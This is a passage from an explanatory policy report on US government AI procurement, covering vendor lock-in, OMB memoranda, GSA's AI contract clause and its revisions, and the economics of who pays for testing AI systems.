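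The Army repeatedly tried and failed to get unlimited rights to the data on the basic Stryker vehicle. In 2024, it gave the vehicle's main contractor a five-year technical support contract worth about $534 million without competition.

Lock-in also delays repairs. F/A-18 maintainers spent more than a decade trying to obtain the rights to a type of radio-frequency cable and have resorted to taking cables from grounded aircraft. On a Littoral Combat Ship, a repair company would not replace a crane's broken hydraulic motor unless the original manufacturer was present. The wait lasted two and a half weeks, which shipyard officials considered quick.

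The Defense Department surveyed more than 200 programs, and half reported gaps in data or rights that hindered competition or stopped the military from doing its own repairs. Programs attributed most of their justifications for buying without competition to these gaps. Nearly half said that contractors had asked an unfair or unreasonable price for the missing data or rights.

These figures don't show how much extra the military paid. The $534 million is the whole price of the Stryker support, and nobody knows what a competitive price would have been because there was no second bidder. GAO also chose its five programs partly because earlier reports had found data problems in them.

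The programs that did get their technical data asked for it while the contractor still had a contract or order to win. When the Army bought a new gun system for the Stryker, it gave better ratings to bidders that offered more data rights, and it received a complete set of technical data. The Navy bought a full set for the F/A-18 as part of its order for the last batch of aircraft. Officials told GAO that their options are limited once production ends.

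The F-35 program is the closest parallel to buying AI as a service. The contractor delivers fixed copies of technical data that are often out of date, so officials pay for access to the contractor's own systems to see the current version. An agency that uses an AI model on the vendor's computers depends on the vendor's systems in the same way from the first day. Unlike the F-35 program, though, it has the advantage that other companies sell similar models.

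### Two AI programs with rights problems

FEMA did not secure the right to share its damage model's results. This could have strengthened the vendor's position, because any state or federal partner that wanted the results would have had to make its own deal with the vendor.

FEMA staff also told the vendor how to make the model more accurate, but they kept no record of this advice. Any improvement that followed stayed in the vendor's model, and a new supplier would have had to learn the same things again. GAO found that FEMA had decided to use the vendor for another 12 months, although FEMA later retired the tool.

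Officials on the geospatial agency's Maven program could not work out before signing contracts which rights they would need in order to run a competition later. They brought legal, program and contracting staff together for a two-day summit on data rights, but still wanted more training on the clauses afterwards. Their later contracts have more specific terms on who owns the data.

Asking for every possible right would not have solved Maven's problem, because demanding more rights than a program needs can raise the price or lead companies not to bid, as GAO notes about weapons. Officials on some of the more established AI programs told GAO that owning data should take priority over owning algorithms. This is sensible because a large set of labeled images can train any company's model, while a three-year-old model may be worth very little.

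### Platforms that hold many programs

Lock-in can be strongest when one company supplies the platform on which an agency runs its other tools. The Maven Smart System combines data from military sensors, data brokers and the open web with AI tools that recommend targets. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that public money paid for its development, but Palantir, a data analytics company, owns it and licenses it to the US military and its allies. The paper argues that the military has little control over technology it mostly rents. Defense contractors normally keep title to software that the government paid for, so lock-in depends more on whether the government's license would let another company take over.

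Google was Maven's main industry partner until 2018, when it withdrew after employee protests and Palantir quickly took its place. Replacing Palantir would now be much harder. A five-year contract in 2024 allowed the department to extend the platform to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*).

In July 2025, the Army combined 75 contracts for Palantir's products into one agreement lasting up to ten years. The agreement has a maximum value of $10 billion, but the Army has not committed to spending that much (U.S. Army, 2025). The Army and other parts of the Defense Department can buy as needed, with discounts that grow with volume, and they no longer pay reseller fees.

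Army officials presented the deal as protection against lock-in. Danielle Moyer, head of the Army's contracting command, said that once the Army had made a minimum purchase, "you don't ever have to use that contract again", according to DefenseScoop's *Army plans big shakeup in software buying practices*. She also said companies would still compete for new programs. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said the Army could leave without having spent money it couldn't recover. In a notice justifying the deal, the Army said it had awarded Palantir the earlier contracts through rigorous competition and that the new one would ensure open system design.

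A legal right to leave is worth less if leaving is expensive. The minimum purchase limits what the Army owes Palantir, but the Army would still have to pay to move data, rebuild workflows and retrain soldiers if it left. The earlier competitions don't rule out lock-in either, because in Williamson's account dependence begins with a competition.

Volume discounts can also make it harder for a rival to win part of the work. Suppose the Army buys Palantir software with a list price of $100 million a year and pays $80 million after a 20 percent discount, but the discount falls to 10 percent if it buys less than $80 million at list price. If the Army replaced software listed at $30 million with a rival's, it would pay Palantir $63 million for the rest and save only $17 million. The rival would have to charge less than that for the Army to save money, even though the software it replaced cost $24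 million after the discount.

Palantir's role has kept growing. In August 2026, a Pentagon memo directed $244 million to Palantir through 2027 (Jamison, 2026, *Pentagon Memo Directs $244M Funding to Palantir Through 2027*). The memo ordered agencies to find uses for the company's software and did not mention the justifications that the rules require for buying without competition (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*). In September, the Army awarded Palantir $48.1 million to modernize how it manages ammunition (Terrill, 2026, *Army awards Palantir $48.1M to modernize ammo management*). Each new use may be worthwhile, but it also raises the cost of switching to another supplier.

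### Remedies and their limits

Most remedies reduce a particular part of the switching cost. The table uses invented figures to break down the $9 million in the opening example and show how preparation could reduce it to $3 million.

| Part of the switching cost | Unprepared | Prepared | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving and converting data | $1.5 million | $0.2 million | Export rights and open formats |
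| Redoing fine-tuning and prompts | $1 million | $0.5 million | Keeping the training examples; models with public weights |
| Rebuilding agent workflows | $3 million | $0.8 million | Open interfaces |
| Security authorization | $1.5 million | $0.5 million | A second supplier that already has it |
| Retesting | $1 million | $0.5 million | The agency's own set of test cases |
| Retraining and lost work | $1 million | $0.5 million | Staff who already use two products |

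The remedy the Defense Department has adopted most openly is to use several suppliers at once. In November 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for contractors to keep at least two qualified sources for critical parts of a program, according to Bright and colleagues. The next month, the Navy added Google and Oracle to its cloud suppliers through competitive orders (Gamboa and Nguyen, 2025, *Department of the Navy Awards Cloud Computing Task Orders*).

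A second supplier costs money and helps only if it can take over the first one's work. In the example, preparation lowers the incumbent's ceiling by $2 million a year, so it is worth paying for if it costs less. NAVSEA had systems with both Amazon and Microsoft in 2025 but still placed an order with each without competition. Running several clouds also causes technical problems. After reviewing 24 agencies, GAO recommended that the Federal CIO Council, a group of agencies' technology chiefs, address the use of several vendors at once.

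**Open interfaces** put a layer of software between the agency's tools and the supplier's product, so staff can replace the product without rebuilding everything else. Containers similarly package a program so it can run on any company's cloud. NAVSEA promised to use containers that aren't tied to one provider in its future work. USAi, GSA's chatbot platform, gives agencies several companies' models on a platform the government controls.

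Bright and colleagues cite military experiments in which software drew on more than 50 data sources through standard interfaces and was available more than 99.5 percent of the time. This is good evidence that portable data systems can work, but the paper gives no figures comparing the design's cost with that of a single vendor's. Swapping a data source is also easier than swapping a model whose behavior people rely on, and a common interface may leave out the features that made one product attractive.

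**Models with public weights**, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, let an agency run the model on its own computers or on any company's cloud. The agency can keep a fine-tuned version for as long as it likes, and no vendor can withdraw that version or raise its price. But the agency has to pay for computing and find staff who can run the model, and it may have to accept a weaker one. It can also become dependent on the contractor that operates the model. Bright and colleagues note that a 2022 Defense Department memo on open-source software contains a similar warning about dependence on expertise.

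An agency can get export rights cheaply if it asks for them before the award. Bright and colleagues want contracts to go beyond OMB's required terms and give the government unlimited rights to any model trained on its data, including the weights. A small firm that builds a model to order might accept that, but the developer of a general-purpose model probably would not, since the weights are its main asset. An agency can get much of the benefit by keeping the fine-tuning examples, prompts, corrections and test results, which would help any new supplier start.

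Nobody has a good estimate of what all this would save. A paper published by NetChoice (2025), a trade association whose members include Google and Amazon, claims that real competition could cut the government's $20 billion a year in software spending by at least 15 percent, or $3 billion. In 2023, the same writer had estimated the savings at $750 million. The 2025 estimate covers all software and assumes that an extra customer costs a software company almost nothing. That isn't true of many AI products, because answering each question uses computing power.

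### When dependence is worth its price

Deep integration with one supplier can be the better choice. Suppose an integrated system is worth $4 million a year more to the agency than a portable one, because its parts work together and staff don't have to maintain the connections. If lock-in lets the supplier charge $10 million a year instead of $8 million, the agency is still $2 million a year better off. Specialized investments are often what makes a relationship productive, and Williamson thought buyers should protect them with suitable terms, such as long contracts and agreed ways to settle disputes, rather than avoid them.

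The Army justifies its Palantir agreement partly on the grounds that one contract is simpler to run than 75 and lets officials see when they are buying the same software twice at different prices. It has not published a comparison of the agreement's cost with that of a more open design, so outsiders can't tell whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks of depending on one supplier.

Integration is easiest to defend when the agency settles renewal prices and exit terms before it commits. The Army's agreement sets out discounts for up to ten years, which is better protection than a one-year introductory offer. But a price agreed in advance doesn't help if the product falls behind its competitors, which could easily happen within ten years. The GSA official's warning against committing to the next AltaVista applies here because the best product may come from a company that has not yet bid.

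## What do federal rules now require of AI contracts?

Most protections against lock-in are cheap only if an agency asks for them before signing a contract, and since 2025 federal policy has directed officials to ask for several of them. OMB's memoranda set out what AI contracts should cover, but these requirements don't bind a vendor until an agency writes them into a contract. In 2026, after two drafts and nearly seven months of argument with industry, GSA wrote a standard clause that does this for chatbots and similar products.

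### Uses that need extra safeguards

A contracting officer first has to know what the program office will do with the AI, because OMB attaches conditions to the riskiest uses. The conditions appear in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, an April 2025 memorandum usually called M-25-21. Much of the memorandum is about increasing AI use. Each agency had to name a chief AI officer, and large agencies had to publish a strategy for removing obstacles to AI. The chief AI officer is responsible for both promoting AI and overseeing its risks.

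A use counts as high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that seriously affects someone's rights or safety. The VA system that helps assess benefits claims would probably qualify, but a chatbot that drafts emails would not. For a high-impact use, the agency must test the system before using it, write an impact assessment, monitor the system and train the people who run it. It must also keep a person accountable for decisions, give those affected a way to appeal, and ask users and the public for feedback. Agencies had until April 2026 to meet these requirements or stop using the system.

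These conditions make a specialized tool more expensive to adopt than a general chatbot, which adds to the existing bias toward chatbots. They also give officials a reason not to classify a use as high-impact. For example, a model might score disability claims while a clerk signs each decision. If the clerk follows the score 98 percent of the time, the score determines most outcomes, but the agency can argue that the clerk makes the decisions.

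Enforcement is mostly internal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a required practice if following it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical work, but must report the waiver to OMB. A person whose claim was rejected partly because of an AI model's output can't sue under the memorandum.

### What OMB wants in the contract

The companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, applies to solicitations issued from about the end of September 2025 and to older contracts when agencies extend them. Each of its main terms changes what a vendor can gain from a sale.

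Agencies must bar vendors from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without explicit consent. Because this data is valuable to vendors, they might accept less money for a contract that lets them train on it, so the ban may raise the price slightly. The ban is also hard to enforce, since officials can't see what data a company uses to train its next model.

**Intellectual property and portability** terms are meant to settle who owns what and let the agency take its data and models elsewhere. If they work, they lower the cost of switching vendors, which reduces the maximum an incumbent can charge at renewal.

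**Price transparency** requirements are aimed at contracts that are cheap in the first year and expensive in the second. Vendors made their one-dollar offers in August 2025, a few weeks before the memorandum's terms took effect.

On **performance**, the memorandum encourages agencies to describe the result they want, monitor quality and tie incentives to it. It also calls for vendors to notify agencies before adding new AI features to products already in use, which would have helped GSA when its maintenance software gained a chatbot.

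Agency staff have to write and enforce all these terms themselves. The memorandum contains no standard wording, so two agencies buying the same chatbot could ask for different terms, and a large vendor could refuse the version it liked less.

M-25-22 replaced M-24-18, a Biden administration memorandum from September 2024, and kept much of its commercial content, including the limits on training and the terms on portability and pricing. It merged the earlier categories of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into the single high-impact category. It dropped the instruction that vendors of such systems report serious incidents within 72 hours, along with separate guidance on biometric systems and environmental impact. It also added a preference for AI developed and produced in the United States.

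Neither 2025 memorandum covers national security systems, which include much of the Defense Department's most consequential AI, such as its targeting software.

### Neutrality as a contract term

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires agencies to buy only large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, that follow two "unbiased AI principles". These are truth-seeking, which means accuracy and openness about uncertainty, and ideological neutrality. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke the principles and failed to correct the problem, the vendor must pay to decommission the system.

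OMB's memorandum M-26-04, issued in December 2025, explains how to carry out the order. Agencies must put the principles into their contracts for these models and collect the vendor's acceptable use policy, a technical summary of the model or system, and guidance for users. Agencies also need a way for users to report bad answers. OMB advised agencies not to demand especially sensitive material such as model weights.

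The documentation is useful whatever one thinks of the order, because written descriptions make it harder for a vendor to leave an agency guessing about its product. The neutrality requirement is much harder to put into a contract. An official can check a model's answers against known facts, but no accepted test shows that an answer about immigration or abortion is neutral. A vendor that could lose a contract over such an answer has a reason to tune its model to the views of whichever administration is judging it. In *'Hallelujah'*, a FedScoop article, Will (2026) reports that procurement law specialist Jessica Tillipman called the requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually".

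### GSA's first draft

On March 6, 2026, five days before OMB's deadline for agencies to update their procedures, GSA published a draft clause for its own contracts. Under GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), contracting officers would have inserted it in every solicitation and contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". The draft turned OMB's preferences into obligations:

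- **Ownership.** The government would own its data and any "custom developments". According to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government*, these included changes to a model that resulted from training or fine-tuning it under the contract. Government data included feedback from officials. A term like this might have given the government a claim to any improvements that came from FEMA's advice on its damage model.
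- **License.** Agencies could use the system for any lawful government purpose, and the clause would override the vendor's usual commercial terms, according to JD Supra's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026). This would have settled in the government's favor the question that had just divided Anthropic and the Defense Department.
- **Foreign components.** Contractors could supply only "American AI Systems", developed and produced in the United States.
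- **Liability.** A vendor that lost its contract for breaking the terms could owe the cost of decommissioning.

GSA planned to add the clause to thousands of existing contracts through a routine update, and gave the public two weeks to comment. The draft quickly drew criticism (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*), and GSA then extended the deadline to April 3 and postponed the update.

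The American-only rule would have left the agency with fewer bidders, because modern AI products combine software from many countries, including open-source libraries whose contributors nobody tracks by nationality. A company that could not certify every part would have had to stay out or risk a false certification.

### The June draft and who objected

GSA published a second draft in the Federal Register on June 17 and held a public listening session in July. The draft covered only large language models that process government data, and exempted those built into common commercial products or incidental to the main purpose of a purchase, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. It replaced the American-only rule with a review of the risks of foreign control. The Professional Services Council (2026), which represents government contractors,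 welcomed that change, the narrower license and the protection of contractors' own intellectual property.

The new argument was about which companies in the supply chain should carry the obligations. The draft named four roles: developer, system operator, system integrator and service provider. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explain in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the draft's terms would apply to companies in these roles even if they had no contract with the government.

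Suppose an integrator downloads a model with public weights, runs it on its own computers and sells an agency a service built on it. The rule would have required the integrator to get the model's publisher to accept the government's terms, even though the publisher never sees the agency's data and may not know the agency exists. Nvidia, the chipmaker, argued that the rule would shut such publishers out of government work. Palantir objected that a platform company would have to answer for the behavior of models it didn't build. It called this "a fundamentally flawed and irrational assumption" and asked GSA to withdraw the rule, arguing in part that GSA had no authority to impose a government-wide rule.

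*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes more than 75 comments, including these two. In another, ACT (2026), an association of app developers, asked for a fixed period to correct problems before an agency could end a contract. BSA, a software trade group, wanted the clause to apply mainly to companies that develop models, and not to service providers unless they run custom systems for the government. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, whose members sell commercial products to agencies, said integrators could not guarantee a model's neutrality or stop its provider from having people review content.

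The companies stood to gain from saying so. Palantir sells a platform that runs other firms' models, and Nvidia sells chips used to run open ones. But the objection about control makes economic sense. A penalty improves behavior only if the party that pays it can prevent the problem. A firm that can't prevent it will raise its price to cover the expected penalty, or decline to bid.

Four civil liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy & Technology, objected on other grounds, warning about the neutrality terms, which banned vendors from embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" in their models.

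### What changed in the final text

GSA finished the clause at the end of September by updating *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, a memo its senior procurement executive first issued in January (Koses, 2026). The clause took effect on October 19 as a class deviation, so it is binding policy at GSA although formal rulemaking is still to come. GSA can also rescind it without a new rule.

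| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Contracts for AI capabilities | Contracts in which a language model processes government data, with exceptions | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Companies below the main contractor | Little distinction between roles | Developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Subcontractors that do AI work and handle government data |
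| Foreign control | American AI only | Review of risks | Restrictions remain, with exceptions for fully open models and open-source components |
| Neutrality | Unbiased AI principles | Unbiased AI principles | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity |

The new test for subcontractors follows Nvidia's argument that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship" (quoted in Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause probably no longer covers the publisher of a downloaded model, because the publisher handles no government data. The main contractor is still responsible for the whole product and must make its best efforts to vet its subcontractors.

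Contractors don't have to pass the restrictions on foreign control down to suppliers of fully open models, meaning models whose developers publish the architecture, weights, code and training data. Few well-known models qualify for this exception, since most developers that release weights don't release the training data.

The term "unbiased AI principles" is mostly gone, although a vendor must still provide related documents and testing methods on request. The government also kept the right to check models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that the phrase could mean different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an official could still use the new wording to pressure a vendor, but that it left less room to do so than the drafts did.

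### Data, custom work and deletion

The final clause defines more precisely who owns what. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), a contractor's background data now includes reference material and knowledge bases that it had before the contract or developed independently of it. This protects, for example, a legal publisher whose database supplies a chatbot's answers. Otherwise, an agency might have claimed some of the publisher's text because it appeared in the output.

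The clause also protects "government usage context", meaning records created by an agency's use of the model that show how the agency works. If an enforcement office asks a chatbot 400 questions in a week about one shipping company, the questions together reveal an investigation, even though none may be sensitive alone. The definition covers records in the aggregate, much as Tillipman had proposed in July. Vendors want usage records to improve their products, so the clause takes away something of commercial value. An agency would struggle to detect a breach unless someone inside the company reported it.

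At the end of the contract, the vendor must permanently delete government data and custom developments, including fine-tuned weights and embeddings, and document the deletion. This protects confidentiality, but it could also destroy material a new supplier would need. Officials can direct otherwise in writing, and an agency that wants to keep its training examples and corrections should collect them before the deletion starts.

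### When the model changes

A company that charges a flat subscription earns more if it serves customers with a cheaper model, and users may not notice slightly worse answers. The clause makes such a switch riskier because the vendor must tell the government within seven calendar days about a material change that makes the output more biased, weakens the model's guardrails, or degrades its performance or truthfulness.

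Zava (2026) points out in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the seven-day notice period starts when the company identifies the change. If a model that sorts 1,000 claims a day gets worse on day 0 and the vendor notices on day 20, the notice may arrive on day 27, after the office has sorted 27,000 claims with the weaker model. Because vendors have to report only the changes they identify, the deadline gives them a small reason not to test very hard. Agencies can correct for that only by running their own tests.

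When a vendor plans to replace a model, it must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new models side by side for at least 30 days if the new model is a major version and 15 if it is a minor one. Thirty days is just about enough for careful testing. A reviewer who checks 100 answers a day needs 20 working days to check 2,000, and 30 calendar days contain about 21 working days. In 15 days, the same reviewer could check just over half of those answers.

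An integrator that resells another company's model has less control. It must pass on the developer's retirement notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor once it is available. In a current example from Zava, Anthropic gave 61 days' notice when it announced on September 30 that it would retire one version of Claude on November 30.

### Testing, suspension and violations

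The government can run its own automated tests on the deployed system, and the vendor must make best efforts to provide the tools to do so. Officials who cannot make a vendor test its system after the award, as happened with FEMA's planning tool, could at least run tests themselves. Testing the deployed system matters because a vendor could otherwise offer a separate copy that performs better than the one employees use.

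The government can also suspend use of a model at any time. The final version is harsher here than the June draft, which allowed suspension only until the vendor had dealt with the performance problem. How much the threat worries a vendor depends on how it gets paid. A company that charges by the token loses revenue immediately, while one that collected a year's subscription in advance loses nothing at first unless the contract provides for a refund. Officials are unlikely to suspend a tool their staff can't work without.

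A contractor that commits a material violation of the clause must notify the contracting officer within 72 hours. M-24-18 had the same deadline for reporting serious incidents, but a model can cause harm without anyone violating a contract. The strongest enforcement may come from outside the agency. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly bills the government while concealing a material violation can owe three times the damages, and an employee who knows about it can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered.

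### The 25 percent cap

The final clause limits what a vendor owes for decommissioning after a termination for cause to 25 percent of the affected order. Suppose a small firm bids for a $4 million order, estimates a 2 percent chance of termination for cause, and expects decommissioning to cost $3 million. Without a cap, it would need to add $60,000 to its price to cover the risk. With the cap, which is $1 million for this order, it needs to add only $20,000. If the agency did terminate for cause, it would pay the other $2 million.

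That is a reasonable division for an ordinary order, because it leaves the vendor with a real penalty without deterring small companies. It works badly for promotional prices. On a $1 order, the cap would be 25 cents, however much the agency had spent connecting the product to its systems. Usage-based pricing without a minimum creates a similar difficulty, since the order's value may be small when the problem appears.

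| Term | Incentive it changes | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Government owns its data and custom work | Vendor gains less from agency records and from lock-in | Contracting officer, with little view into the vendor's systems |
| Seven-day notice of harmful changes | Swapping in a weaker model without telling anyone becomes riskier | Program staff, if they run their own tests |
| Side-by-side access to a new model | Vendor has less power to force a switch on its own schedule | Program staff, who must finish testing in time |
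| 72-hour notice of violations | Hiding a violation becomes more dangerous than admitting it | Contracting officer, Justice Department and whistleblowers |
| Right to test and suspend | Vendor has to perform in daily use as well as in a demonstration | Agency officials |
| Capped decommissioning costs | Vendor bears part of the cost of failure | Contracting officer, after a termination for cause |
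| Terms for subcontractors | Main contractor has a reason to choose its suppliers carefully | Main contractor |

Several of these duties require only "reasonable efforts" or "best efforts". To show a breach, an official has to prove that the company didn't try hard enough, which is harder than proving that it failed. This wording made vendors more willing to accept the clause. Ross Nodurft, head of the Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, still thought parts of the clause could keep companies out of the government market.

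### Which purchases the clause reaches

GSA wrote the clause for its government-wide contracts, the largest set of which is the Multiple Award Schedule. GSA scheduled Refresh 34, the update that adds the clause to the schedule, for November 6. Companies normally have 90 days to accept such an update, so some schedule contracts could lack the clause until February 2027 even if GSA keeps to that date. Contracting officers may add it to existing contracts sooner.

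A Defense Department agreement signed outside GSA doesn't carry the clause unless officials choose to copy it. The clause also doesn't apply to purchases of AI other than language models. Homeland Security's facial matching software isn't covered, and neither would be a model like FEMA's that only judges damage from images, although errors in either can hurt people more than a chatbot's mistakes.

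The clause also does not apply when a contractor uses AI only in its own internal systems, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. The Coalition for Common Sense had warned that broad wording would discourage contractors from using AI, and this exemption removes that obstacle for the firm that reviews an agency's archive. But that firm could also put the agency's case files through a commercial chatbot without following the clause's training limits or deletion requirement. Other privacy and information security rules would still apply, but the agency might never learn that the firm had used AI on the files.

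The European Union divides AI purchases by risk instead of by technology. A group of public buyers supported by the European Commission updated the EU's model contractual clauses for AI in March 2025. The clauses have a full version for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk and a lighter one for the rest. They are voluntary, and a public body can attach them to its ordinary contract. The full version requires the supplier to manage risks throughout the system's life, document its data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and cooperate with audits. It would suit models that judge damage or match faces, which GSA's clause does not cover. But the European clauses leave price, intellectual property and liability mostly to the main contract, so they have less effect on what a supplier earns by locking in a customer.

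## Who pays for testing AI systems, and who does it?

GSA's new clause gives agencies the right to test the chatbots they buy, but someone still has to pay for the tests. Assurance means the testing, documentation and monitoring that show a system is safe and performs as required. It takes skilled people and a lot of time. The agency and the public get most of the benefit because they would suffer if the system failed, so suppliers tend to do less assurance than would be worthwhile.

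### Why contractors neglect quality that nobody measures

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who have several duties, only some of which their employer can measure. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would concentrate on basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests didn't cover.

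In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, giving more attention to one task makes it harder to attend to the others, so higher pay for a measured task draws effort away from an unmeasured one. The harder a task is to measure, the weaker the incentives for competing tasks should be. Sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus, even when one task can be measured well.

Under a firm-fixed-price contract, a company keeps every dollar it saves, so it has an incentive to skimp on testing. The agency can easily see whether a system arrived on time, but not how carefully the company tested it. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that Laffont and Tirole used concern about quality to help explain why governments sign cost-plus contracts. Award fees are meant to solve the problem by letting officials judge quality, but weapons contractors usually collected most of that money even on troubled programs.

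Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, asked when a government should hire a contractor and when it should use its own employees. Their main example is prisons. No contract can cover everything that affects safety, so a company can save money by hiring cheaper guards without breaking its terms. If the company puts effort *e* into cutting costs, it saves *c(e)*, and the service becomes worse by an amount worth *b(e)* to the public:

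company's gain = c(e) − e

society's gain = c(e) − b(e) − e

The company ignores *b(e)*, so it cuts costs further than is best for society. It also has a stronger reason than a government employee to look for improvements, because it can ask for a higher price for them. Hart and colleagues concluded that contractors are generally cheaper and that their quality may be higher or lower.

They were less worried about weapons, because the government can require a weapon to meet well-specified performance standards. An agency can do some of this with AI, for example by requiring a tool that sorts benefit claims to agree with expert reviewers on 95 percent of 2,000 test cases. But if one claim in 10,000 involves an unusual situation that the tool handles badly, there is only an 18 percent chance that the 2,000 cases include even one.

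Agencies can also write requirements for how people use a system. Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, suggest a clause requiring that staff be able to override every recommendation and that both the recommendation and the final decision be recorded. Before accepting the system, the agency would have typical users work through realistic cases. This could show, for example, that staff don't have time to use the override button. They have not yet tried their approach on a real purchase.

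### What a $500,000 test is worth to each side

Suppose a contractor has built a claims system. A serious failure would cost the contractor $1 million and the agency and the public a combined $19 million. A $500,000 test would cut the chance of failure from 10 percent to 2 percent.

The test reduces the expected loss by 8 percent of $20 million, or $1.6 million, which is more than three times its $500,000 cost. The contractor gains only 8 percent of $1 million, or $80,000. It has a strong reason not to run the test on a fixed-price contract, because doing so would leave it $420,000 worse off.

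**Liability** could change that. The contractor would pay for the test once its share of the loss exceeded $6.25 million, because 8 percent of that is $500,000, the cost of the test. It would also raise its price by about $525,000 to cover the test and the added risk, but the agency would still save about $1.1 million because its expected loss would fall from $1.9 million to $275,000.

Liability works only if the contractor can pay. A start-up with $3 million in the bank can't lose more than that, so it would gain at most $240,000 from the test and would still skip it. The agency must also be able to prove that the contractor was responsible. If it could prove this only half the time, the liability would have to be $12.5 million to have the same effect.

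A company with many customers may test its product even if the contract includes no penalty. If a public failure would cost it $7 million in profits from other buyers, the test pays for itself. This is a good reason to expect more testing of popular commercial products than of systems built for one agency, although the incentive depends on customers hearing about the failure.

Paying separately for testing removes the contractor's reason to skip it. The agency pays $500,000, and its expected loss falls by $1.52 million. But if the contractor runs the test at a fixed price, it can spend $100,000 on a weak test, write an impressive report and keep the other $400,000. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving tasks that are easy to measure to one worker and tasks that are hard to measure to another. For an AI system, that means hiring a firm other than the contractor to test it. The agency could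 check the tester's work by planting a few known faults and seeing how many the tester finds.

**Cost reimbursement** also leads the contractor to run the test, because it gets its $500,000 back and keeps the $80,000 gain. But it also pays for tests that aren't worth their cost. Suppose a second $500,000 test would cut the chance of failure from 2 percent to 1.9 percent, which is worth only $20,000. The contractor would be reimbursed for that test and gain $1,000, so it would have a small reason to run it.

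Hart and colleagues describe a similar experience with American hospitals. Cost-plus payment proved extremely expensive, and the later move to fixed fees raised concerns about the quality of care.

A cost-sharing formula can lead a contractor to run useful tests and skip needless ones. If the contractor pays a share *s* of any extra cost, it runs the first test when *s* × $500,000 is less than $80,000, or when *s* is below 16 percent. It skips the second test when *s* is above 0.2 percent.

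| Contract | What the first test costs the contractor | What it gains from fewer failures | Runs the useful test? | Runs the needless test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | $500,000 | $80,000 | No | No |
| Fixed price, liable for $8 million | $500,000 | $640,000 | Yes | No |
| Incentive fee, 70/30 share | $150,000 | $80,000 | No | No |
| Incentive fee, 90/10 share | $50,000 | $80,000 | Yes | No |
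| Cost-plus-fixed-fee | Nothing | $80,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Labor-hour, 10 percent margin | Nothing; it earns $50,000 | $80,000 | Yes | Yes |

Hourly contracts give firms a reason to avoid using AI in their own work, but they also reward firms for testing it, because testing takes billable hours. The push toward fixed prices reverses both effects.

The example assumes that both sides know the chance of failure. In practice the contractor usually has a better estimate than the agency, and no reason to disclose a high one before the sale. Officials can refuse to pay for a needless test only if they can recognize one, and agencies often lack the technical staff to do that.

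### Two ways to buy a test

FEMA bought its disaster-planning tool through an existing contract on GSA's schedule to save time. Officials told GAO that this limited the AI-related terms they could add. They had wanted tests after the award to improve the tool's planning features but could not require the vendor to run them.

FEMA could perhaps have hired another firm to test the tool, but that would have required a separate purchase and probably the vendor's cooperation. GAO doesn't link the tool's later retirement to the lack of testing, or report that the tool harmed anyone. So the case shows how an agency can lose the power to demand tests, but not what those tests would have found.

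The Army's Project Linchpin, which provides shared infrastructure for the service's AI, bought test and evaluation services under a separate contract. This resembles the division of labor that Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend. Linchpin officials told GAO that the traditional approach of developing a system for five years and then maintaining it doesn't fit AI. A single acceptance test at the end of development also fits AI badly, because the model may change soon afterwards. GAO doesn't report what the Army's testing cost or found, so Linchpin is an example of the arrangement but not evidence that it works better.

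GSA did the testing itself for USAi. Officials said they were testing several companies' models for reliability before awarding multiyear contracts. An agency has the most influence at that stage, because a vendor that refuses to cooperate can lose the sale.

The test cases matter as much as the timing. OMB's purchasing memorandum says agencies should run independent evaluations on data the vendor can't access. Otherwise, a vendor could tune its model to the test. The memorandum also says the data should be as similar as possible to what the system will handle in use. For example, FEMA staff expected their damage-assessment model to be less accurate on images from regions its training data didn't cover, so good results from one part of the country would have been weak evidence of its accuracy in another.

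### What vendors tell buyers about their own tests

An agency that can't afford to test a product can ask the vendor for its own test results. Many state and local governments do this with the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions about a product's design, training data, performance and other matters. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies, publishes the form, which Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied in *Disclosure or Marketing?*

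Kuehnert and colleagues examined 39 completed FactSheets and spent more than 20 hours interviewing 19 people from vendors and government agencies. Two of the researchers scored the answers from 1 to 3, using criteria from the Center for Democracy & Technology.

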